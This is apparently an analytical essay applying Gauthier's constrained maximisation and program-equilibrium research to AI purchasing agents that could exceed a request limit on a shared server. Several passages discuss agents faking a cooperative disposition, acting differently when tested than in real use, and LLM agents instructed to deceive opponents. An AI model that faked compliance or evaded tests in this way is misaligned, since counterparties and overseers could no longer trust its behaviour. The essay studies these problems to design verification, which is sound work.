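An agent that adopts the rule early needs a nearly perfect test for telling partners from exploiters, but a mediocre test is good enough once most agents are constrained. The first constrained agent earns 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that it mistakes an exploiter for a partner, while everyone around it earns 1. It breaks even only if it never makes that mistake.

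Rearranging the condition shows that an agent benefits from being constrained when the share of constrained agents, *r*, is greater than *q*/(*p* − *q*). With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, that threshold is one agent in eight. If operators copy whatever earns more, constrained agents spread when their share starts above one in eight and die out when it starts below. Agents that keep to the limit with everybody become less common whatever their starting share. Because *r* is the share among the agents that this agent meets, the policy can survive in a small marketplace where constrained agents mostly deal with each other, even when it can't in the wider market.

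Agents that honour the limit unconditionally make constraint less profitable. If half of the agents are constrained, using the same test, and the rest are straightforward, a constrained agent earns 0.30 more than a straightforward one. If some of the straightforward agents start honouring the limit with everyone, a constrained agent earns 2 from each of them and a straightforward agent earns 3. The advantage of constraint therefore shrinks as more agents honour the limit unconditionally, and it disappears once they make up a third of the population. An operator who deploys such an agent is also rewarding exploiters.

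The most profitable policy in that population would be to honour the limit with constrained agents and break it with agents that honour it unconditionally. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, recommends this policy, and the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote a program that behaves similarly. A designer who wants agents to honour the limit with unconditional cooperators too needs a reason other than the operator's payoff.

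Gauthier also applies his argument to public goods, but it is harder to apply to groups than to pairs, because a constrained agent on a shared server can't honour the limit towards some agents and not others. If it honours the limit only when everyone else in the group is constrained, recognition is perfect, and nine agents in ten are constrained, it will be in such a group 81 per cent of the time when there are three agents, but only 39 per cent of the time when there are ten. With 101 agents, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. A looser rule, such as honouring the limit when most of the group is constrained, would produce cooperation much more often, but it would also let a straightforward agent in the group use the fast server and earn over 1 more than the agents that honour the limit.

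### Whether a useful disposition justifies the act

Even if agents can recognize each other's dispositions well enough, the argument still needs two steps, which Macintosh separates in *Two Gauthiers?*. The first is that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, and the second is that it is rational to act on it once acquired. The translucency condition supports only the first step.

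Macintosh attacks the other step by spreading the game out in time. Both agents reveal their dispositions, then the first agent chooses, and then the second does. Before the first agent chooses, a constrained disposition benefits the second because it induces the first to cooperate. Once the first agent has cooperated, the disposition can no longer influence that choice. With the running payoffs, the second agent now gets 2 by keeping the disposition and 3 by dropping it. Gauthier counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that is beneficial to adopt, and at this point that is the straightforward one. So the second agent should defect by Gauthier's own standard. An informed first agent foresees this and doesn't cooperate.

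If the agent couldn't drop its disposition, the partner would be safe. But Macintosh says an irrevocable disposition would force the agent to cooperate without making cooperation rational. The agent would have had good reason to acquire a disposition that later makes it act irrationally.

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier calls adopting conditional cooperation the egoist's last act as an egoist. From then on she chooses by a different principle, and if she goes back to egoism whenever it benefits her, she never really gave it up. This is a fair account of what having the disposition involves, but it doesn't explain why an agent that is free to reconsider shouldn't do so. Macintosh's objection therefore still applies to such an agent.

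People might also pretend to be constrained and defect when it suits them. Gauthier admits that pretence is sometimes the best policy but denies that it always is. Others may be too good at detecting it, or keeping it up may be too much of a psychological strain, and then the best way to get the benefits of cooperation is to be a genuine cooperator. Here he relies on facts about people rather than the logic of the game.

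The philosopher Holly Smith also argued that even a useful intention to cooperate doesn't give a rational agent strong enough reason to carry it out. *The Rationality of Cooperation in One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Hernandez, 2025) defends Gauthier against Smith with an improved "Rationality of Perseverance Principle", meant to supply that reason. Any such principle needs limits, because some useful intentions are very harmful to carry out. For example, a purchasing agent might threaten to flood the server, badly harming both operators, unless its rival honours the limit. The threat may be worth making, but if it fails, carrying it out only adds to the damage.

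In 1984 Gauthier held that it could be rational to carry out a deterrent threat that had failed, because it had been rational to adopt the intention to do so. Ten years later he still defended keeping assurances, but not carrying out failed threats. On his revised view, an agent should compare how it does by giving its word and keeping it with how it would have done had it never given its word. A purchasing agent that gives and keeps an assurance ends up with 2, against 1 if it had given none, so it should keep it. An agent that carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if it had never made one, so it should not carry it out. The revision rules out the server-flooding agent's behavior, but Macintosh's question remains, since an agent that has already received the other's cooperation can still get 3 by breaking its word.

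By 2013 Gauthier no longer described cooperation as a constraint on maximising. He rejected the idea that a rational agent must make the best reply to whatever others do, and held that rational agents aim at efficient outcomes. This view is closer to team reasoning and offers a self-interested operator less than his 1986 argument, in which he at least compared the operator's own payoffs.

McClennen's alternative is resolute choice. A resolute agent settles on a plan and later acts on it because it is the plan, without evaluating each step as if the plan didn't exist. McClennen doesn't think this agent acts against its preferences when it cooperates. When it considers the outcomes on their own, it still prefers the one in which it alone defects. But its preferences among the available actions depend on the context, including the plan it has adopted, and by those preferences cooperating is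 best. He therefore finds the label "constrained maximiser" slightly misleading. He also insists that he is appealing to individual rationality, since resolute agents who know each other to be rational do better for themselves.

McClennen argues that preferences that shift with context are useful in some situations and hence rational, though most theorists treat them as a defect. Macintosh's question applies here too, because a preference that is useful before the other player moves can leave the agent worse off afterwards. Resolute choice describes well how an agent would have to be built to cooperate in the last round, but it is less successful at persuading an agent built differently.

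### Changing what the agent wants

Macintosh's own solution is to change the agent's preferences so that cooperating becomes the maximising choice and no constraint is necessary. He defends the idea at greater length in *Preference's Progress* (1991). The difficulty is finding preferences that an agent starting from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma would have reason to adopt.

He begins with two orderings suggested by the economist Amartya Sen. An agent with "other-regarding" preferences ranks mutual cooperation first, then cooperating alone, then defecting alone, then mutual defection. It cooperates whatever the other does, so exploiters profit from it. An agent with "assurance" preferences ranks mutual cooperation first, then defecting alone, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone. It cooperates if it can see the other cooperate first. But when two such agents act in secret, each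 can be left waiting for a reason to expect the other to cooperate, and knowing that both would like to cooperate isn't such a reason.

If each agent cooperates if and only if the other does, nothing gets cooperation started. Macintosh, following the philosopher Richmond Campbell, calls this the circularity problem. The conditional rule "honour the limit if the other agent does" has the same problem.

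Macintosh's ordering avoids this by making the agent respond to the other's preferences instead of its action. Roughly, the agent most prefers to defect against known or likely defectors and against anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally. It next prefers mutual cooperation, then cooperating with agents that share these first two preferences, then exploiting such agents, and lastly cooperating alone. When two agents with this ordering meet and know each other's preferences, neither has reason to defect under its strongest preference, and both have a reason to cooperate.

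Macintosh acknowledges that this solution is puzzling, because someone who gives up a preference in order to satisfy it no longer has it when it is satisfied. He also asks whether people can control their wants directly. These doubts are serious for human beings, but with an AI agent, the operator can keep the old preference for the highest payoff and set up the agent to want something else.

### When both operators are choosing

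The translucency condition takes the share of constrained agents as given. According to Franssen, the argument therefore applies only to a single actor entering a population of people who follow their rules and don't choose strategically. He finds that two rational actors facing each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

The running example shows what goes wrong. Let two operators each decide which kind of agent to deploy, and use a test that passes 90 per cent of constrained agents and 10 per cent of straightforward ones. This operator's average payoffs are:

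| | Other operator deploys a constrained agent | Other operator deploys a straightforward agent |
|---|---|---|
| **This operator deploys a constrained agent** | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| **This operator deploys a straightforward agent** | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Constraint is the better choice for an operator only if the other operator also chooses it, so there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both choose constraint and one in which neither does. Gauthier's argument shows that the first, better equilibrium exists if *p* is more than twice *q*, but not that two rational operators will reach it. To choose constraint, each must think there is more than a one in eight chance that the other will choose it too, and the other's choice depends on a similar guess.

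*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* points out that players must be able to detect dispositions, and that how well each can do so must be common knowledge among them. An operator with an excellent test for dispositions gains little if its rivals believe the test is useless and so deploy straightforward agents.

The table is also no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, as the economist Ken Binmore complained. In the original game, each player chooses independently. If one player's choice can respond to the other's disposition, they are playing a different game, and cooperating in it doesn't show that cooperation is rational in the original.

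McClennen describes a case where this is plainly right. Two players announce their choices, and each may revise after seeing the other's. A referee carries out the choices only when both players stand by them. If one player switches to exceeding the limit, the other will switch too, so neither can end up with 3, and ordinary self-interest leads both to honour the limit. McClennen says that a constrained maximiser in such a game is just a more effective straightforward maximiser.

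Gauthier could reply that his case is different, because a constrained agent that has recognised its partner could still take 3 but doesn't. The reply is sound if the agent can defect at that point, but then Macintosh's objection applies. If it can't, Binmore is right about the game. A designer can accept Binmore's conclusion, since the aim is for agents to keep to the limit, not to vindicate cooperation in a game with hidden dispositions. But the designer has to show that the deployed agents are in the changed game.

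### What changes when the agent is software

*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* criticizes Gauthier for never specifying how people would adopt a disposition that binds their later choices. For AI agents, a developer can train the disposition into the model, or an operator can write it into the instructions. The operator can also put the rule in ordinary code outside the model that blocks requests above the limit unless the other agent has failed the test.

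These methods differ in how much they leave to the agent. An agent told to maximise profit, and to honour the limit because doing so attracts cooperation, could work through Macintosh's argument itself and conclude that the stated reason for honouring the limit is gone once the rival has committed itself. An agent whose instructions state the rule without that reason is less likely to reason this way, and one behind a hard-coded limit can't act on the argument even if it accepts it. Macintosh would say that such an agent is forced to comply and doesn't do so rationally. That matters to a philosopher trying to derive morality from reason, but it needn't matter to an operator who wants to earn 2 instead of 1.

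The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes between intending to follow a strategy and being designed or bound to follow it. If a player only forms a visible intention, it is unclear why anyone should expect the player to carry it out when the player would do better by ignoring it. Conditional strategies make more sense as designs for agents that will meet many opponents. Transparent agents may also do better by binding themselves to irrevocable "action protocols" than by following whatever they intend at the time.

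But an operator may easily be able to revoke a protocol that its agent can't. The operator can edit the prompt, remove the hard-coded limit or switch to another model, and the other agents may see no sign of the change. Macintosh's sequence can then occur with the operator in the agent's role. The operator deploys a constrained agent, other agents come to recognise it as constrained, and the operator replaces it with one that exceeds the limit. The original agent's disposition wasn't defective, but the operator is in the position of Hobbes's Foole and never gave up the preferences that made exploitation attractive.

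An agent can gain a lot by faking constraint. In a population where half of the agents are constrained, and with the same test as before, an openly straightforward agent earns an average of 1.10 per encounter and a constrained one earns 1.40. An agent that passes the test as often as a constrained one but always exceeds the limit earns 1.90. An operator who would adopt constraint because it earns more would therefore have the same reason to fake it, if faking went unnoticed.

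Gauthier's answer to pretenders is weaker for AI agents than for people. He expected the strain of pretending to deter some people, and he thought that honesty, once adopted, might be impossible to give up. A company that swaps one model for another faces no such strain, and it can remove the old disposition by changing a setting. The only part of his answer that still applies is that pretending may fail because others are good at detecting it.

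Faking also makes the test less useful to everyone else. Suppose a quarter of the operators who intend to exploit others present a constrained agent when anyone checks and run a different one afterwards. Their agents pass 90 per cent of the time, as genuinely constrained agents do, which raises the overall share of exploiters that pass from 10 per cent to 30. Constraint then pays only if more than half of all agents are constrained, whereas one in eight was enough before. If about 44 per cent of exploiting operators fake, constraint doesn't pay however many agents are constrained. Faking costs almost nothing in this example, so nothing would keep the proportion below that level.

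A developer may update a model that many operators use, and the new version may treat the limit differently. An operator who wrote the original instructions in good faith could then be running an exploiter without knowing it. Other agents that still treat the exploiter as constrained lose 1 in each encounter, just as they would to a deliberate cheat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate publicly before acting. That could help others recognise a company's announced policy on respecting request limits, but it helps much less with a prompt, which one employee can edit without any such deliberation. In the translucency condition, *p* and *q* therefore have to describe how well others can recognise the operator's continuing policy, including its willingness to leave the agent unchanged.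 Inspecting the agent does little for a supplier's other customers if the operator can replace it the next day.

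## Letting agents check each other's policy before acting

Gauthier relied on people's ability to read one another. Software agents might do this better, because one program can read another's code before acting. Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), turned Gauthier's agents into programs that inspect each other, and these "moral robots" did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, reports that Danielson wrote them in Prolog, a programming language for logical inference, and let them recognise each other's strategies in single encounters. Danielson wanted single encounters because he regarded cooperation for future gains as mere selfishness.

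### Conditional and reciprocal cooperators

Danielson's conditional cooperator, a coded version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with agents whose own cooperation depends on getting cooperation in return, so it exploits agents that cooperate with everybody. Philipps compares the two to merchants. A conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at the fair price, while a reciprocally cooperative one does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

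Suppose recognition is perfect and a market consists of three equal groups: agents that always honour the request limit, straightforward maximisers, and one of Danielson's two types. The average payoffs are:

| | Market with conditional cooperators | Market with reciprocal cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| **Danielson's agents** | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| **Agents that always honour the limit** | 1.33 | 0.67 |
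| **Straightforward maximisers** | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The reciprocal cooperators earn more and drive out the unconditional agents much faster. Once the unconditional agents are gone, straightforward maximisers have no one left to exploit and earn only 1. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson defended it by arguing that conditional cooperators, by supporting naive agents, also sustain the agents that exploit them. Philipps likens this to a farmer killing the rabbits in his fields to get rid of the foxes, and thinks that examples with real people in place of the rabbits show that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

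Both of Danielson's types face the circularity problem that Macintosh described. Programs that try to predict each other can loop forever. A program can avoid the loop by comparing its text with the other program's, by proving something about the other program, or by stopping at random.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, formalized the idea of conditional moves. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the others' text and outputs an action for its player, or a probability for each action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

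Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both purchasing agents run it, the texts match and each operator gets 2. If one operator submits anything else, the other agent exceeds the limit, and the operator who deviated gets at most 1. There is no loop because the program never has to predict what the other will do. The economist R. Preston McAfee had described the same method in 1984, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022).

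This works in a single encounter, with no later punishment, because the operators fix their programs before the programs read each other. An agent therefore can't drop its disposition after the other has cooperated, the way Macintosh's second player could. But submitting a program that will run as written is a binding commitment, so agents that cooperate this way aren't strictly cooperating "without coordination".

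Comparing texts also works in large groups, which Gauthier's agents found difficult. If 101 agents run the same file and one operator switches to a program that exceeds the limit, the other hundred agents see the difference and exceed it too, so the operator who switched gets 1 instead of 3. But a harmless change in formatting has the same effect, and then everyone loses 1. Agents from separate developers would rarely have identical text.

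Tennenholtz also proves, more generally, that program equilibria can produce any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies can reach, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. In the purchasing agents' game, that minimum is 1. In one equilibrium, agent A exceeds the limit half the time while agent B always honours it, which gives A's operator 2.5 and B's operator 1. B's operator gains nothing from this arrangement but can't do better by leaving it. Two programs that always exceed the limit are also in equilibrium. Agents that can read each other's code can therefore sustain cooperation, but it isn't the only stable outcome, and some stable outcomes are unfair.

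### Cooperating on proof

A less brittle program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Mihály Bárász and colleagues published such a program, FairBot, in 2014. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although one might expect both of their proof searches to fail, since each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains this result using Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. The theorem concerns what one can prove from the standard axioms for whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic. Because one can code programs and proofs as numbers, arithmetic can express statements about programs and its own proofs. Löb's theorem is that if arithmetic proves "if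 X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X.

Arithmetic can't prove this condition for every statement X, even though one would hope that everything provable is true. If X is a contradiction, then proving "if X is provable, then X is true" amounts to proving that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

For two purchasing agents that both run FairBot, the argument goes as follows:

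1. Let X be the statement "both agents honour the limit".
2. Suppose X has a proof. Then each agent's search finds the proof it needs, each agent honours the limit, and X is true.
3. Step 2 uses nothing except the text of the two programs, so arithmetic can carry out the same reasoning. It therefore proves "if X is provable, then X is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves X.
5. A proof therefore exists, both searches find it, and both agents honour the limit.

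The theorem's proof uses a statement that refers to itself. Let L be the statement "if L is provable, then X is true". Suppose L is provable. Then arithmetic can also prove that L is provable, and from L and the fact that L is provable it can derive X. So X is provable, and by the theorem's condition X is true. This shows that if L is provable, then X is true, which is what L states. We have therefore proved L, and since L is provable, X follows.

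FairBot keeps to the limit only if it has a proof that the other agent will too, so no agent can exploit it, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs. If both operators use FairBot, one who switches to a program that exceeds the limit gets 1 instead of 2, so two FairBots are in equilibrium.

Cooperation fails if designers reverse the default, so that an agent honours the limit unless it finds a proof that the other will exceed it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that FairBot exploits this more trusting program. Swapping "honour" and "exceed" throughout FairBot's text produces the trusting program, and the same swap turns every proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions when they meet. Because FairBot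 can't be exploited, it exceeds the limit and gets 3, while the trusting program honours it and gets 0. By the same symmetry, two trusting programs both exceed the limit, just as two FairBots both honour it.

Bárász and colleagues also described PrudentBot, which resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. Before cooperating, it also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects, so it exploits unconditional cooperators. If the other program also searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the other's search will fail. This can't be proved in arithmetic without assuming that arithmetic is consistent, so PrudentBot makes that assumption. Real programs have to limit the length of the proofs they consider, and Duclaux and colleagues show that proving a search fails may then require a longer proof than the search allows. So it can be harder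 for such a program to identify agents it could safely exploit than to identify partners.

FairBot is far from practical. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that a version with a limit on proof length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough, but Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to determine how their programs would behave, because running the programs' searches would take too much computation. An open tournament in 2013 gave entrants' programs access to each other's source code. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

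### Copying a simulated opponent

Running another program is usually easier than proving theorems about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

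When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level, the simulated program has a probability ε of cooperating without running another simulation, which ends the chain. Every program above it then copies that choice, so both agents cooperate with certainty. The chain has 1/ε levels on average, or twenty if ε is 5 per cent.

A larger ε saves computation but gives more away to exploiters. Against a purchasing agent that always exceeds the limit, the simulating agent honours it with probability ε and exceeds it otherwise. The exploiter earns

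3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

which is no more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2. (Oesterheld's own bound is 2/3, because the payoffs in that paper are 4, 3, 1 and 0.) With ε at 5 per cent, an exploiter earns 1.10 and its victim 0.95. In terms of Gauthier's translucency condition, the program always recognises its own kind and mistakes an exploiter for a partner with probability ε. It therefore beats straightforward maximisation once more than one agent in nineteen uses it.

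A rival that acts at random can exploit a simulating agent under some payoffs. If the payoff for exceeding the limit alone is 5 instead of 3, a rival could honour the limit at random three times out of four. The simulation and the real encounter use separate random draws, so the simulating agent will sometimes honour the limit when its rival doesn't. With ε at 5 per cent, the rival averages about 2.16, more than the 2 it would get by always honouring the limit. This doesn't happen with the original payoff of 3, because both agents honouring the limit is then worth more to each than the average of exceeding it alone and honouring it alone. Where that condition doesn't hold, a designer could make the simulation reuse the random numbers from the real encounter. The problem matters for language models because they usually choose their words partly at random.

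Groups of three or more are a more serious obstacle. The 2024 paper *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains that a program of this type can't run more than one simulation without risking infinite recursion. With three purchasing agents, each would have to simulate two others, and each of those would simulate two more. The simulations are certain to end only if ε is at least 1/2. Deterring an exploiter still requires an ε of at most 1/2, so only 1/2 works, and even then the average number of simulations is infinite. With four agents, the simulations are certain to end only if ε is at least 2/3, so no value meets both requirements.

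### When agents see only part of the policy

All these programs need the other agent's complete text, which few operators would want to share. Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when a program receives only a signal that narrows down which program it is facing.

A player has undetectable deviations if it can switch to a program that takes any action it likes without changing the signal the other player receives. If both players can do this, the only outcomes of non-random program equilibria are the equilibria of the original game, so the two purchasing agents would both exceed the limit. An agent can respond only to the signal it receives. If its rival switches to exceeding the limit and the signal stays the same, the agent's response stays the same too, and the rival collects the extra 1, just as it would without any inspection.

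In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent that can exceed the limit undetected is enough to prevent cooperation. It will exceed the limit, and the other agent, however transparent, is then better off doing the same. Gauthier's condition leads to the same conclusion. Constraint benefits an agent only if *p* is more than twice *q*, but the two are equal if exploiters can look exactly like constrained agents.

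Duclaux and colleagues also tested signals of intermediate quality, using a library of eight programs that included FairBot, the trusting program, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. Some signals reflected similarities in how the programs behaved, and others similarities in their code. The researchers measured transparency as the share of a player's uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80 per cent to the other being a program it would cooperate with.

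With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 0.47 of the uncertainty, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. The researchers then started with random mixtures of programs and let the successful ones spread. Every population at or above this threshold ended up cooperating fully, and none below it did. A caution of 0.5 lowered the threshold to 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for code-based ones. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency.

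The single sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption. The outcomes of two pairings in the library depend on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs, so Duclaux and colleagues had to assume an answer. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

The 0.48 figure is also not a suitable target for the purchasing agents. In the experiment, a player who cooperated lost 1 and gave the other 3, whereas an agent that honours the limit loses 1 and gives the other 2. With the experiment's payoffs, Gauthier's condition becomes *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(2*r*), so in an evenly split population the ratio must exceed 2, compared with 3 for the purchasing agents. The random starting mixtures also hide how hard it is to be the first constrained agent, which Gauthier's condition makes obvious. A random mixture of eight programs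 will usually contain more than a tiny share of conditional cooperators, but a market in which one operator has just adopted the rule contains only one.

Gauthier's *p* and *q* are also better quantities to measure in a real agent. The amount of information in a signal matters less than whether the signal separates agents that will honour the limit from those that won't. A signal that identifies which of a hundred developers built an agent carries a lot of information, but it is useless if every developer's customers can instruct their agents either to honour the limit or to break it.

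### Language models that read each other's rules

Language models can read code and plain-language rules without proving anything, which might make inspection more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models do this. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments removed and the strategies' names disguised, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

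If those errors were equally common for cooperative and uncooperative programs, then at 84 per cent accuracy agents would do better by being constrained once a little under a quarter of all agents were. Real agents could be harder to judge, because the people who wrote the test strategies weren't trying to mislead a language model. A program's cooperation with a pure cooperator also doesn't show what it would do when it meets another conditional program. Models have improved greatly since o4-mini, but better models help with disguising bad intentions as well as detecting them.

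Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, every copy wrote a Python program that played ten rounds of either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. The programs could read each other's code, and each copy saw its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents were the only ones to use feints, and they made the most attempts at exploitation, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents. The agents told not to deceive or exploit relied heavily on countermeasures.

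So being able to write deceptive code gave these agents little advantage over opponents who could read it. But the experiment can't show how much cooperation code reading would produce in a single encounter, because ten rounds leave time for retaliation. Cooperation may also be less likely when agents learn their policies by trial and error. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies didn't converge on cooperation, even though transparency can make cooperation an equilibrium.

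Glass uses strategies written in plain language instead of code. In his game, one player, the dictator, receives 60, reads the other player's strategy, and decides whether to split the 60 equally or keep everything. Every strategy plays both roles. Glass wrote up nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide what each would do when facing each of the others. The highest-scoring strategy was Mirror, which shares if and only if the other would share with it. It scored 59.1, against 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for never sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same pairings and agreed with Opus on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

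When Mirror meets Mirror, the circularity returns, because the rule is consistent with both agents sharing and with both keeping everything. Nothing in its text favours either outcome. FairBot reaches cooperation here through Löb's theorem and Oesterheld's program through its random stops, but Mirror has no such mechanism. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the set-up and not to the strategy. Two operators using different models couldn't assume their agents would make the same choice.

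Glass's game also favours cooperation more than the purchasing agents' game does. A player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, whereas the ratio for honouring the limit is two to one. In Glass's game, a neutral judge also carried out every strategy exactly as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

The dispute between Gauthier and Danielson reappears in the results. A strategy called Cooperation Coalition, much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, takes from agents that share with everyone. Another, Chivalry, takes from any agent that would exploit those sharers. Glass tried 2,000 random starting mixtures in a model where successful strategies strongly tend to replace others. In about 80 per cent of them, the unconditional sharers almost disappeared. In the other 20 per cent, Chivalry survived and protected them.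 So even when agents can inspect each other's policies, what happens to those that cooperate with everyone depends on whether enough others punish their exploiters.

### What an operator can show about a deployed agent

In these experiments, agents read the actual text that governed their opponents. A purchasing agent on the market is harder to inspect. It consists of a large neural network, a prompt, surrounding software and an account with the supplier. The operator will usually keep the prompt secret, and if it rents the model from a developer, it may not have the network's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) to show anyone. As long as the operator can rewrite the hidden prompt without any visible change, its agent may be able to deviate from the shared policy undetected, however much else the operator reveals.

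Publishing the software around the model lets others see how the agent handles the model's decisions, including any hard-coded cap on requests. It doesn't prove that the operator is running that software. If the operator also publishes the weights and the prompt, a rival can simulate the agent, as Oesterheld's program requires. The rival would still have to guess what information the agent will have when it decides, and the prompt might reveal the highest price the operator is willing to pay. Reading the weights directly helps little because, as Levine notes, even the engineers who build such models often can't follow how they reach their decisions.

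In a black-box test, a rival or an auditor gives the agent a series of tasks and observes what it does, without seeing the prompt or weights. The results are evidence only about the tasks tested. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can change its program's behaviour on every untested input without being noticed, so testing deters cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from a real encounter. An agent that keeps to the limit when a tester asks it to buy printer paper may still flood the server when scarce concert tickets go on sale. The operator could also replace the agent after the test.

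**Hardware attestation.** Some processors can provide signed evidence of which software they loaded. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Another operator can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a program it has read. It can also include a fresh random number in its request to make sure that the report isn't an old one. The agent's weights and prompt can remain private throughout. If the fingerprint doesn't cover the prompt, the agent's operator can still change the prompt freely. If it does, others can confirm that the prompt is the same as before but can't see what instructions it contains.

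Attestation also requires trusting the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from such processors, and an operator that owns the machine has physical access to it and a reason to cheat. An operator that rents its model would need the developer's cooperation, because the model runs on the developer's hardware.

**Cryptographic proofs.** An operator or developer can publish a fingerprint of a model's weights, then attach to each output a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it from a given input. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so the weights stay secret, and the prompt can too. Unlike attestation, this doesn't depend on trusting a chip. But generating the proof takes far more computation than running the model, a serious drawback for an agent that makes many quick decisions.

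A proof of this kind identifies the model behind an output, but it doesn't show what the model would do in another situation. Knowing the model's identity is informative only if someone trustworthy has tested that model with the same prompt. The operator could also run the model twenty times and present the proof for whichever answer the operator prefers, unless the proof fixes the model's random choices in advance.

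None of these methods can show another operator that an agent has a constrained disposition. But for a request limit, the other operator only needs to know how many requests the agent can send. Both operators could route their agents' requests through a small public program and use attestation for that program alone. The program would compare the fingerprint reported by the other operator's processor with its own, cap the number of requests if they matched, and lift the cap if they didn't. This is Tennenholtz's program, except that the comparison relies on hardware. Each operator could keep its model and prompt secret and change them at any time, because the program would still enforce the cap. If an operator replaced the public program, its fingerprint would no longer match, but this would go undetected until the next check, so the checks would have to be frequent.

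The method works for rules that a short program can apply, such as a limit on the number of requests. A rule such as "negotiate in good faith" requires judgement, so the program checking it would probably have to be a language model. The other operator would then face the original problem of predicting what a neural network will do.

Even for a request cap, attestation can show that a compliant program is running, but not that the operator has no second agent buying through another account. To rule out a second agent, the operators would need help from the supplier, which sees all the traffic and could refuse any request that didn't come through an attested program. A supplier with that much control could also enforce the cap itself.

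## Relying on the agents reasoning alike

To inspect each other's agents, operators have to reveal a program or install one that a rival can check. Two agents that reason alike might cooperate without either step, and without messages, promises or penalties. If a purchasing agent knows that its rival works through the same problem in the same way, it can expect the rival to reach the same conclusion. It then expects a payoff of 2 if it honours the limit and 1 if it exceeds it. This is close to cooperation "without coordination" in the strict sense. But the argument is disputed, because neither agent's choice affects the other's.

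### Superrational players and identical twins

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this way of thinking "superrationality". A superrational player assumes that a symmetrical problem has one right answer and that every other superrational player will find it. They will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and they do better if they all cooperate. Roemer's Kantian player asks which strategy it would like everyone to play, while Hofstadter's player predicts that everyone will play it. Hofstadter had twenty friends play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma for money, hoping they would cooperate, but fourteen defected.

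An agent can most safely predict that another player will choose as it does when that player is its copy. *A Case for Cooperation*, an online essay, imagines a prisoner whose partner is her clone in an identical cell. Since the two will act alike, she is choosing between both cooperating and both defecting. The essay then replaces the clone with a sibling. The siblings' shared upbringing influences both their choices, so each choice is some evidence about the other, even though neither sibling can influence the other from a separate cell. The essay argues that cooperating is the better choice once the correlation between their choices is strong enough.

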